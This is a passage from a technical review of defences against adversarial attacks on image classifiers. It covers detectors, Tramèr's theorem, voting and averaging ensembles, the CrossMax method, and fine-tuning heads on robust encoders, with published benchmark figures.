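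Keeping the detector's weights secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen's detector on separate halves of the data and attacked one. The resulting images also evaded the other copy 84% of the time, or 98% with 28% more distortion. A private detector on a frozen public encoder may be even easier to imitate, since the attacker needs to train only about 3,000 weights.

All ten methods failed against an attacker who knew about them. The ones that used a second neural network were the least effective. The best one ran the classifier many times while randomly switching off some of its units, and flagged images whose predictions varied. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took about five times as much distortion, but the changes were still imperceptible.

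Some detectors had learned quirks of a dataset. One told clean and attacked MNIST digits apart by picking up changes to the border pixels, which are almost always black in the originals. On CIFAR-10, it found no difference between clean and attacked images. Another measured how typical an image's final hidden features were for its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image looked *more* typical than the original 80% of the time. The DINO plots show clear separation between clean and attacked features, but only for one dataset and one attack, so they are weak evidence that a detector will work on others.

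Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of clean images. The DINO detector trained at 0.03 does very well by this measure against PGD at the same budget, catching about 99.6% of attacks and wrongly flagging about 0.6% of clean images. But at the same setting, it catches about 14% of Carlini-Wagner images.

### Robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

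In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that detection loses most of its apparent advantage over classification when the detector has to withstand every attack within a budget. Detection seems easier because it doesn't require identifying what the picture shows.

Take a system that may either classify an image or reject it. It is robust on a clean image x at budget ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn this system into a classifier that always answers and is robust at ε/2. Given a possibly attacked image x̂, the classifier does the following:

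1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts.
3. Return the label of that image, or guess if there isn't one.

Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of x. The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Any image x′ that the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε from x. The original system is robust at that distance and has accepted x′, so its label for x′ must be correct. The new classifier therefore makes no more errors at ε/2 than the original system makes at ε.

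The classifier constructed in the theorem is impractical because it must search every nearby image, which is intractable for a neural network. So the theorem doesn't rule out a robust detector that is easy to run, even where no practical classifier is robust at half the perturbation budget. Tramèr argues against expecting one because nobody knows how to gain robustness through extra computation at test time. Current evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of training data, and his construction needs no extra data. A reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε, but it can lose clean accuracy.

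Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims of 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

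The same check can be applied to the DINO detector if it rejects the images it flags. The false alarms (0.6%), missed attacks (0.4%) and ordinary head's clean errors (2.5%) add up to 3.5%, so accuracy with rejection is at least 96.5% at ε = 0.03. If this held for every attack within the budget, it would imply a classifier with 96.5% robust accuracy at 0.015, or about 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison, which used adversarial training of the whole network, gets 79% at 4/255. The comparison is rough because the nine-class task may be easier, but 96.5% from a standard frozen encoder would be remarkable.

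The full ETH Zurich system never rejects an input, so it is already an ordinary classifier. Treating its 99.5% as robust accuracy would imply a stronger result than the theorem does, because the figure applies at the full budget of 0.03.

### Correcting the features of every image

A defence can apply the same correction to every image instead of sending suspected attacks to a specialised head. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) applies this approach to a system that detects defects in manufactured products. The system passes a few pictures of normal products through a frozen DINOv2 encoder and stores the features of each image patch. It then scores a new picture by how far the features of its most unusual patches are from the nearest stored features.

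The defence has two parts. A small network, the purifier, learns from clean and attacked versions of the normal pictures to move attacked features back towards the clean ones while leaving clean features unchanged. The system also repeats the scoring on eight slightly shifted copies of the image and takes the median score for each patch. Shifting misaligns the perturbation with the encoder's patch grid, which should weaken the attack.

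Nearest-neighbour distances give poor gradients for an attack, so Khan and Krawczyk trained a second small network, the probe, to predict the distances. They ran 20 PGD steps through the probe at a budget of 8/255. They also tested an adaptive attack, which computes gradients through the purifier and averages them over random shifts. The table shows results with four normal images per product. Each score is the percentage chance that the system rates a random defective image as more abnormal than a random normal one, so guessing scores 50.

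| Dataset | Clean, no defence | PGD, no defence | Clean, defended | PGD, defended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5 | 25.8 | 97.7 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| VisA | 91.2 | 24.9 | 89.5 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| MPDD | 78.7 | 32.1 | 76.3 | 59.4 | 55.4 |

The defence lowers the score on clean images by at most 2.4 points and stops the attack from reversing the ranking of normal and defective products. Khan and Krawczyk conclude that it holds under adaptive attack, but the adaptive results are modest, and the score of 55.4 on MPDD is only slightly better than guessing. On VisA, the adaptive attack does slightly less damage than ordinary PGD even though the attacker has more information, so it is probably not the strongest possible attack. Khan and Krawczyk did not run AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, because it needs a classification head and their system has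 none.

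## Voting and averaging over several classifiers

A system can run several classifiers on every image and combine their answers, instead of choosing one head for each image. Rando and colleagues describe the hope that an attack may fool one architecture without fooling every model in the ensemble. They did not test this, because their own ensemble only switched between two heads.

There are three common ways to combine the members:

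- Averaging adds up the members' probabilities or raw scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total.
- Majority voting counts each member's top class once, regardless of its confidence.
- Random choice picks one member for each image and uses only its answer.

One very confident classifier can outweigh the others in an average but not in a vote. Choosing a classifier at random makes the attacker guess which one will be used.

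### Three heads on one encoder

Suppose three heads are equally accurate on attacked images, and the vote is right only when at least two of them are right. The vote's accuracy then depends on whether the heads err on the same images.

| Each head is wrong on | Vote correct, independent errors | Vote correct, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of images | 97.2% | 90% |
| 30% | 78.4% | 70% |
| 60% | 35.2% | 40% |
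| 98% | 0.1% | 2% |

In the second row, the vote fails when exactly two heads are wrong (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%) or all three are (0.3³ = 2.7%). Voting raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4% if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 70% if they are identical. When each head is wrong more than half the time and the errors are independent, voting lowers accuracy. The last row is relevant because adversarially trained linear heads on standard encoders scored below 2% in the tests by Hua and colleagues.

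An attacker can do better than either column suggests, because fooling two of the three heads is enough. If each head is wrong on 30% of images and every successful attack fools exactly two heads, the vote is wrong on 45% of images.

Heads on one frozen encoder are also unlikely to make independent errors, because they all receive the same feature vector z = f(x). For linear heads with weights W_i and constants b_i, averaging the raw scores gives

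$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(W_i z+b_i)=\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}W_i\Big)z+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i .$$

Averaging the logits of several linear heads gives another linear head, so averaging a hundred of them can't produce anything that training a single one could not. Voting or averaging probabilities produces a more flexible classifier, but its output still depends only on the feature vector z, so overlapping features impose the same limit on it as on any single head.

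The shared encoder also makes it harder to train the heads to differ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) describes a penalty on members whose gradients point the same way, and reports better accuracy under transfer attacks. With a frozen encoder, the gradient for head i is

$$\nabla_x L_i = J_f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L_i ,$$

where the matrix J_f(x) describes how small pixel changes move the features. The heads can have different gradients with respect to z, but J_f(x) is the same for all of them. If some pixel changes move the features unusually far, they do so for every head.

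*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that adversarial examples transfer between separate networks because the networks learn similar brittle features, which are useful for classification but easy to change. Heads on one encoder all use exactly the same features. The attacks in *Headless Horseman* (2020) and the task-agnostic attacks on DINOv2 need only the encoder, so the attacker doesn't have to know the heads.

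A shift in the features may not fool every head. One head might rely on features that the attacker can barely change, while the other two rely on features that are easier to change. The two weaker heads would then outvote the robust one, and the defender would do better to use the robust head alone.

### Ensembles of whole networks

Separate networks can differ more, but this alone doesn't make them robust. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) averaged the probabilities of two large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture but different random initial weights. They gave some pairs only ordinary training. For others, they adversarially trained each network separately or trained the pair as one model, computing each attack against the averaged output and updating both networks together. The table gives accuracy after 500 PGD steps at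 8/255.

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One wider network, about as many weights as two | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one model | 52% |

Combining two separately trained networks raised accuracy by three points over a single network, no more than widening a single network did. Training the two together raised it by eight points. The separately trained pair looked much better under a shorter attack, with 38% accuracy after 20 steps.

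Joint training also made the members depend on each other. The four networks in one ensemble individually scored between 24% and 44% under the strongest attack, but the ensemble, which averages all four, scored about 49%. One network alone got only 49% of clean images right, while the ensemble got 88%. In effect, the researchers had trained one large network with four branches. Adversarially training several heads together on a frozen encoder would likewise be training one larger head, and the larger head in the ETH Zurich trial collapsed as ε grew.

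*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) combined three CIFAR-10 networks that were already robust, one trained with standard PGD adversarial training and the others with TRADES and MART, two variants that use different loss functions. Adding up the networks' raw scores gave 51.9% robust accuracy, less than TRADES or MART achieved alone. On adversarial images crafted against this sum, TRADES and MART were still right about two-thirds of the time, but the PGD-trained network's wrong scores were large enough to outweigh theirs. A majority vote of the same three networks reached about 57%, compared with 54.9% for the best member.

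Voting seems to have helped more when the networks were trained with different loss functions. Attacks on two TRADES networks pointed in more similar directions (average cosine 0.485) than attacks on a TRADES network and a MART network (0.365). A vote among three TRADES networks scored 54.9%, less than a point above a single TRADES network. The best combination of three from a pool of seven methods scored 59.8%, compared with 57.6% for its best member.

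A vote has no useful gradient, so these results depend on finding another way to attack it. At each step, Devvrit and colleagues attacked the least confident of the members that still gave the right answer. Against the mixed ensemble, this lowered accuracy to 57.3%. AutoAttack on the sum of the raw scores left it at 65.2%, so using only that attack would have overestimated robustness by about eight points.

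The absolute scores in both studies are now out of date. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) lists 73.7% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. The comparisons within each study are still useful, and in both, the gains came from ensemble members that had already been adversarially trained.

### CrossMax and predictions from intermediate layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robustness without any adversarial training. They noticed that an attack on a network's final answer leaves most of its intermediate layers largely unaffected. A linear head on an earlier layer often still recognises the dog in a picture that the whole network classifies as a car. Attacks aimed at early, middle or late layers mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. They therefore put a linear head on every layer and combined the answers with a method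 called *CrossMax*:

1. For each head, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class gets zero.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any head now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the remaining scores, or the third-highest when the heads come from layers of the same network.
4. Pick the class with the highest result.

Suppose three heads give the classes dog, cat and frog the scores (4, 2, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (0, 12, 1). The attack has fooled only the third head, but that head's score of 12 for cat gives cat the highest average. After the first step, the scores are (0, −2, −4), (0, −1, −2) and (−12, 0, −11). The second step changes only the frog scores, which become −2, 0 and −9. The medians are 0 for dog, −1 for cat and −2 for frog, so CrossMax picks dog.

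Both subtractions matter, and so does their order. In a test with ten separately fine-tuned networks at 4/255, CrossMax had 22% robust accuracy. It had 4% or less when Fort and Lakshminarayanan omitted either subtraction or swapped their order.

The full defence retrains more than the classification head. It turns each image into a stack of four noisy copies at different resolutions, which requires a new first layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned the whole network on these stacks, then froze it and trained the linear heads. Combining three such networks, they reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, though the CIFAR-10 figure rests on only 128 test images. On CIFAR-10, a single fine-tuned network scored 41% before they added the layer heads and 53% afterwards, so by their own measurements, most of its robustness came from retraining the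 network on the new inputs.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained single-network versions of the defence with the published code. They found that CrossMax and the random noise were misleading the attack, a case of gradient masking. They therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial images on that version and tested them on the real defence. The table shows how accuracy on 100 test images fell as they improved the attack.

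| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues first reported accuracy near zero because their attack had a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort found the error and described it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). Zhang and colleagues then corrected their results, and the table shows the corrected ones.

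Fort's reply also included a preliminary result from a stronger model with heads on all 54 layers, which kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack. He conceded that the defence was somewhat vulnerable, but argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures because they change what people see too. As evidence, he cited a lecture audience that agreed with the model's wrong answers on two attacked images when choosing from a short list of classes. Two images are too few to show how often this happens. The remaining disagreement is over whether robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is roughly 14% or somewhat over 20%, both far below the original 48%.

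### Choosing a member at random

Picking an ensemble member at random can make a standard test even more misleading. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small image-cleaning network in front of a frozen classifier and briefly trained only the small network on attacked images. They built ensembles of three such models and picked one at random for each prediction or gradient. In the results below, the frozen classifiers had already been adversarially trained at 2/255, and the test attacks on CIFAR-10 used 8/255.

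| | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| After adding its query-based attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

For the adaptive attack, Boytsov and colleagues ignored the cleaning network because it barely changes an image. They computed the attack on the classifiers behind it and used the resulting images against the full system. Choosing a classifier at random raised accuracy by about 50 points under the complete set of AutoAttack methods, but by only three under the adaptive attack, which is within the sampling error for 500 test images. AutoAttack's query-based method tries small changes and keeps those that help, which works less well when a different model may classify the image each time.

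Without the cleaning networks, choosing a classifier at random gave almost no protection, even against ordinary PGD. With three normally trained ResNet-18s, accuracy fell from 92% to 2%. Boytsov and colleagues found that PGD produced images that fooled all three because they shared an architecture. Ensembles of three different architectures, each adversarially trained, kept about 65% accuracy under PGD. But AutoAttack lowered their accuracy to between 29% and 47%, depending on the training budget, slightly below the average accuracy of their members alone.

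*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves that PGD can fail against a system that picks a member at random, even when the members are linear. Suppose two heads have decision boundaries at right angles, each 0.8 away from an image's features, and the attacker can move the features by 1. Following the average gradient moves them diagonally, which is only about 0.71 towards each boundary, so both heads stay correct. Moving them straight towards one boundary fools that head and makes the system wrong half the time. An attack designed to avoid this problem showed that randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than single adversarially trained networks, although earlier tests had found an apparent gain of about 15 points.

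### When combining classifiers is worthwhile

Training several heads on the same features of a standard encoder is unlikely to be worthwhile against an attacker who knows the system. Voting may still help against stored images that fool only some of the heads, and choosing a head at random may slow down an attacker who can only send queries. Extra heads take almost no compute to run, so either use could be reasonable if those are the only attackers the user expects.

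Heads on earlier layers add information, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan appear to have tested something close to a head-only defense. They trained linear heads on every layer of two ImageNet networks and combined them with CrossMax. This kept some accuracy under perturbations of 5/255, whereas averaging the heads left none at around 3/255. However, they attacked CrossMax directly, which Zhang and colleagues later showed can make the attack fail. The result would need to be retested using attacks computed with CrossMax removed.

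A second encoder makes the members more independent, especially if it was pretrained differently. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that attacks transfer well between different architectures trained in the same way, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when the architecture is the same. The DINO results follow this pattern, since attacks transferred better between the two DINO encoders than from either to the supervised transformer. However, each added encoder requires its own full computation, and an attacker who has both encoders can attack them together. Voting helped most clearly when the members were already robust on their own, and a frozen standard encoder does not provide such members.

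## Starting from an encoder that is already robust

The defences described so far all change the head to make up for a standard encoder. A user can instead download a robust encoder, whose developers have already done the adversarial training, and train only a head for the new task. Hua and colleagues trained a linear head for Caltech256 on a robust Swin-B, using only clean images, and the resulting model correctly classified 47.1% of test images under PGD at 8/255. An adversarially trained head on the standard Swin-B scored 0.6%.

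### Carrying robustness over to a new task

An early study of this approach was *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2020). Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, credit it with showing that a model can keep some of its robustness on a new task without further adversarial training.

The main difficulty is that fine-tuning a robust network on ordinary images tends to erase its robustness. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) explains that Shafahi and colleagues countered this by limiting how much training could change the final layer's features. Freezing the encoder goes further by preventing training from changing the features at all. An attacker can then move the features only as far as before, whatever head the user adds.

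A frozen encoder must also have features that suit the new task, and Pogoncheff and Beyeler found that robust encoders trained on simple data often don't. They trained small networks to withstand 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise and blur, and tested them on other kinds. A linear head on a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 scored 16.9% on CIFAR-100, averaged over clean and damaged images. A ResNet-18 trained directly on clean CIFAR-100 images scored 52.0%. The gap disappeared when the encoder came from CIFAR-100 and the new task was TinyImageNet, with scores of 21.0% and 20.6%. These tests show how well the features fit the task, but they don't measure robustness to adversarial attacks because they used only ordinary damage.

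### Robust encoders that users can download

ARES 2.0, a benchmark of robust image classifiers, includes a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-B that its developers trained on ImageNet labels against three-step PGD at 4/255. Hua and colleagues used these two encoders, as did Zhao and Bagchi.

Robust versions of CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 come from Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They took encoders that had finished ordinary pretraining and fine-tuned them on attacked ImageNet images, also at 4/255. For CLIP they used two methods. One, TeCoA, uses ImageNet labels and trains the encoder to match each attacked image to CLIP's text features for the correct class name. The other, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. It trains the new encoder f to give an attacked image nearly the same features that the original encoder f₀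 gives the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| f(x+\delta) - f_0(x) \big\|_2^2 .$$

DINO has no text encoder, so Croce and colleagues could use only FARE for it. They describe the results as the first adversarially robust DINO models, which means the ETH Zurich group could not have tried one in 2022.

FARE is convenient for someone who already has a trained head, because the new encoder's clean features stay close to the original ones and the old head may still work. The loss also limits how far an attacker can move the features, which is the distance R(x) in the margin condition for linear heads. Both f(x) and f(x + δ) lie within √L of f₀(x), so they are at most 2√L apart. But training only estimates the maximum in the loss by running an attack, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee a small R(x).

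### What a head trained on clean images keeps

Hua and colleagues trained each linear head twice, once on clean images and once on images attacked with PGD at 8/255, to find out how much robustness comes from the encoder and how much from adversarial training on the new task. Each cell in the middle columns below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten PGD steps at 8/255. The last column gives the share of the final robust accuracy that adversarial training added.

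| Encoder and task | Head trained on clean images | Head trained adversarially | Share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Caltech256 | 85.0% / 47.1% | 81.8% / 54.5% | 13.5% |
| ViT, Caltech256 | 82.9% / 32.7% | 79.4% / 48.2% | 32.1% |
| Swin, CIFAR10 | 90.3% / 21.9% | 84.2% / 37.3% | 41.3% |
| ViT, CIFAR10 | 89.6% / 19.9% | 84.4% / 35.8% | 44.5% |

Hua and colleagues highlight the result in the top row, the most favourable of the four cases, where adversarial training of the head supplied only about 13% of the final robustness. On CIFAR10, it supplied more than two-fifths.

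Training more weights on clean images destroys most of the robustness. On Caltech256, the robust Swin-B had 0.2% accuracy under attack after the whole network was fine-tuned on clean images, 0.8% after training only the biases and 1.5% after LoRA. Changing even a few weights inside the encoder undid the adversarial pretraining, so a user who wants to avoid adversarial training should leave the encoder frozen.

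Training the head on clean images also takes very little compute, because the user can train it on stored features. On Caltech256 with Swin, adversarial training gained another 7.4 points under attack and lost 3.2 on clean images.

### How many weights to train

Zhao and Bagchi compared four ways of adapting the robust Swin-B to five tasks: Caltech256, the two CIFAR datasets, Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower). They trained each model on seven-step PGD attacks and tested it on ten-step attacks with the same budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

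| Budget 4/255 | Linear head | Head and biases | Head and adapters | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 86.8% / 71.4% | 88.0% / 73.0% | 89.4% / 74.8% | 81.1% / 64.5% |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.5% / 69.0% | 89.3% / 66.9% | 89.4% / 67.3% | 69.1% / 39.3% |
| Oxford Flowers | 81.3% / 62.4% | 86.7% / 69.8% | 83.5% / 66.2% | 85.4% / 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% / 62.7% | 96.5% / 79.3% | 97.5% / 82.6% | 97.7% / 84.0% |
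| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% / 44.0% | 83.0% / 56.1% | 84.2% / 57.5% | 79.2% / 54.6% |

| Budget 8/255 | Linear head | Head and biases | Head and adapters | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 85.8% / 53.4% | 83.5% / 57.4% | 83.2% / 57.8% | 76.3% / 50.2% |
| Stanford Dogs | 88.0% / 34.2% | 86.2% / 37.2% | 85.0% / 36.8% | 65.3% / 24.5% |
| Oxford Flowers | 80.7% / 41.6% | 84.1% / 49.7% | 83.0% / 49.9% | 80.1% / 48.4% |
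| CIFAR-10 | 85.5% / 35.2% | 90.0% / 52.7% | 92.1% / 58.9% | 91.5% / 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2% / 24.8% | 72.3% / 35.3% | 75.1% / 36.9% | 72.4% / 36.2% |

At 4/255, the linear head scores almost 30 points higher than full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs and 7 points higher on Caltech256, but 21 points lower on CIFAR-10 (62.7% versus 84.0%).

Training the biases or adapters is the safer choice overall. Robust accuracy at 4/255 averages 61.9% over the five tasks for the linear head, 69.0% with biases, 69.6% with adapters and 62.1% for full fine-tuning. The linear head beats both biases and adapters only on Stanford Dogs at 4/255, by about two points. The ViT-B/16 results at 8/255 are similar. The linear head is slightly ahead of full fine-tuning on Caltech256 and Dogs and 24 points behind it on CIFAR-10.

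Stanford Dogs is also an unusually easy test of transfer. Its pictures and breeds come from ImageNet, which the encoder was trained on, so the encoder had already learned to tell these breeds apart under attack. The same result is less likely on X-rays or satellite pictures.

Zhao and Bagchi's scores may be slightly optimistic, because they come from the point in training when robust accuracy on the test set was highest. Hua and colleagues used a separate validation set to decide when to stop. In their tests at 8/255, the linear head was the best method on Caltech256, at 54.5% to the runner-up's 53.1%, whereas Zhao and Bagchi found it about four points behind biases and adapters. Both groups used the same encoder, so small differences between methods probably depend on the training settings.

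### Predicting whether the head will be enough

A frozen encoder can pass on its robustness only through features that are useful for the new task. Hua and colleagues therefore expected a linear head to do well under attack wherever it does well on clean images. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they measured the linear head relative to full fine-tuning:

$$T_{\text{clean}} = \frac{A_{\text{head}} - A_{\text{full}}}{A_{\text{full}}}, \qquad T_{\text{robust}} = \frac{R_{\text{head}} - R_{\text{full}}}{R_{\text{full}}} .$$

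The A values are clean accuracies after training on clean images, and the R values are robust accuracies after adversarial training. For the robust Swin-B on CIFAR10, the linear head reaches 90.3% on clean images and full fine-tuning reaches 98.7%, so T_clean is −8.4%. T_robust is −37%. On Caltech256, the clean accuracies are much closer, at 85.0% and 87.9%. T_clean is −3.3%, and T_robust is +11%.

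Across 51 models and five datasets, the two measures had a correlation of 0.896. This is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because Hua and colleagues paired every linear head with every fully fine-tuned network for the same dataset. The 11 models for CIFAR10, for example, produced 30 points on their plot. Those points aren't independent, and all the variation between tasks comes from five datasets. Still, the measure is useful because T_clean doesn't require computing any attacks.

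### Robust Linear Initialization

The head can also serve as a starting point for training the rest of the network. Adversarial fine-tuning usually starts with a random head, so the first updates adjust the encoder to suit a head that has learned nothing yet, which can damage its robust features. *Robust Linear Initialization*, or RoLI, trains the head first:

1. Freeze the robust encoder and adversarially train a linear head on it.
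2. Unfreeze the weights to be trained, such as the biases or the whole network. New adapters or LoRA matrices start at zero, so that they leave the features unchanged at first.
3. Continue adversarial training from there, usually with a lower learning rate.

Hua and colleagues tested RoLI on the robust Swin-B with four fine-tuning methods. The table gives averages over five datasets, with clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

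| Weights trained | Random initial head | RoLI |
|---|---|---|
| Head and biases | 79.1% / 43.7% | 81.1% / 44.2% |
| Head and LoRA | 77.7% / 42.2% | 81.4% / 44.4% |
| Head and adapters | 77.9% / 42.4% | 80.0% / 43.3% |
| Whole network | 76.3% / 40.0% | 84.0% / 46.3% |

Across the four methods, RoLI raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44. Most of the improvement came from full fine-tuning, which gained 6.2 points of robust accuracy. Bias tuning gained only half a point, and on CUB200, a dataset of bird photographs, its robust accuracy fell from 29.9% to 25.7% with RoLI.

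Much of the gain for full fine-tuning comes from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. The linear head alone had already reached 45.5%, with the same clean accuracy as the fine-tuned network. On this dataset, RoLI seems mainly to have stopped full fine-tuning from doing harm. When Zhao and Bagchi repeated the method on Dogs at 4/255, the fine-tuned network scored 64.6%, compared with 39.3% when fine-tuning started from a random head and 69.0% when only the linear head was trained.

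A version of RoLI that needs less compute starts from a head trained on clean images. For full fine-tuning on Caltech256, robust accuracy was 49.1% with a random initial head, 52.9% with a clean-trained one and 55.4% with RoLI, so the clean-trained head provided more than half of the gain. On CIFAR10 it added almost nothing, and RoLI added only 1.7 points.

### A stronger attack changes the ranking

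AutoAttack is a harder test than ten steps of PGD. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these two targets particular wrong classes. The third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs.

Zhao and Bagchi ran AutoAttack on two of their datasets, using 1,000 random test images from each. These are the results for Stanford Dogs.

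| Weights trained | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 69.0% | 52.8% | 34.2% | 26.3% |
| Head and biases | 66.9% | 56.9% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| Head and adapters | 67.3% | 56.6% | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Whole network | 39.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 20.2% |

At 4/255, the linear head drops by 16 points, from first place to third. Biases and adapters lose 10 or 11 points. With 1,000 images, sampling error is about three points either way, so it can't explain a 16-point drop. The four-point gap between the linear head and the biases is less certain. On Oxford Flowers at 4/255, the linear head loses 13 points and the biases lose 6.

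Hua and colleagues found the same pattern at 8/255. On CIFAR10, AutoAttack lowered the linear head's accuracy from 37.3% to 26.6%, but lowered full fine-tuning's only from 59.1% to 54.9%. On Dogs, the linear head had the highest PGD score of any method with a random initial head, but it scored 30.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 36.3% for adapters. Short PGD tests seem to overstate the robustness of linear heads more than that of other methods, and neither study explains why.

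The two studies' results differ sharply at 4/255. Hua and colleagues report 73.5% for the linear head on Stanford Dogs under AutoAttack, almost 21 points above the figure from Zhao and Bagchi and five points above the best of the other methods that started with a random head. They trained their head at 8/255 instead of 4/255 and prepared the images differently, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap, so it is unclear whether the linear head is the best choice even on this dataset.

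Both studies do agree that the linear head weakens as attacks grow beyond the encoder's training budget of 4/255. On Caltech256 under PGD, Zhao and Bagchi found the linear head 8 points ahead of full fine-tuning at 2/255, 7 ahead at 4/255 and 3 ahead at 8/255, but 3 behind at 16/255. Hua and colleagues suggest that a linear head depends mainly on the robustness it inherits from the encoder, while the other methods gain most of theirs during fine-tuning.

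### When to train more than the head

These results suggest a fairly simple procedure:

1. Choose a robust encoder whose training budget is at least as large as the attacks to be resisted.
2. Train a linear head and the whole network on clean images, and compare their clean accuracies.
3. If the head is close to full fine-tuning, keep the encoder frozen. On Caltech256, a gap of about 3% was small enough.
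4. If the head is well behind, adversarially train the biases or adapters as well.
5. Compare the finished candidates under AutoAttack, since PGD may put them in the wrong order.

The 3% threshold is based on very few datasets, so a user near it should try both options. Even when retraining only the head works well, adversarially training biases or adapters often works slightly better and takes only a little longer.

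Training only the head still has two advantages. It can be done without computing attacks, since only a frozen encoder kept much robustness after clean training on Caltech256. It also lets several tasks share the encoder. If each task has its own biases or adapters, the features differ, and the system has to run the encoder separately for each task.

*SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another option for vision transformers, which is to fine-tune only selected layers. It combines this with sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The block-wise experiments by Siddiqui and Breuel suggest including early layers if the encoder is not robust yet.

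### Choosing the encoder

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained encoders, five of them robust, on six small datasets with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. It tests each encoder in three ways: training only a linear head, fine-tuning the whole model for five epochs, and fine-tuning it for fifty. It uses either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, whose loss combines errors on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

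Robust encoders took the top three places both with a linear head and after five epochs of full fine-tuning. After fifty epochs of full fine-tuning, the best model was a standard ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k, and the best robust encoder came ninth. ConvNeXt-B averaged 66% accuracy, compared with 30% for the top-ranked linear head. These averages include clean images and images with ordinary damage as well as three kinds of adversarial attack, so they are not robust accuracies. The accuracies under attack are probably too high, because each image seems to have received only one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

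The top model's advantage may come from its larger pretraining dataset. Among ConvNeXt-B encoders pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, the robust one averaged 55.4% and the standard one 54.7% after fifty epochs with TRADES. A robust encoder may therefore add little for a user who can adversarially train the whole network for many epochs, but it helps much more when the user can train only the head.

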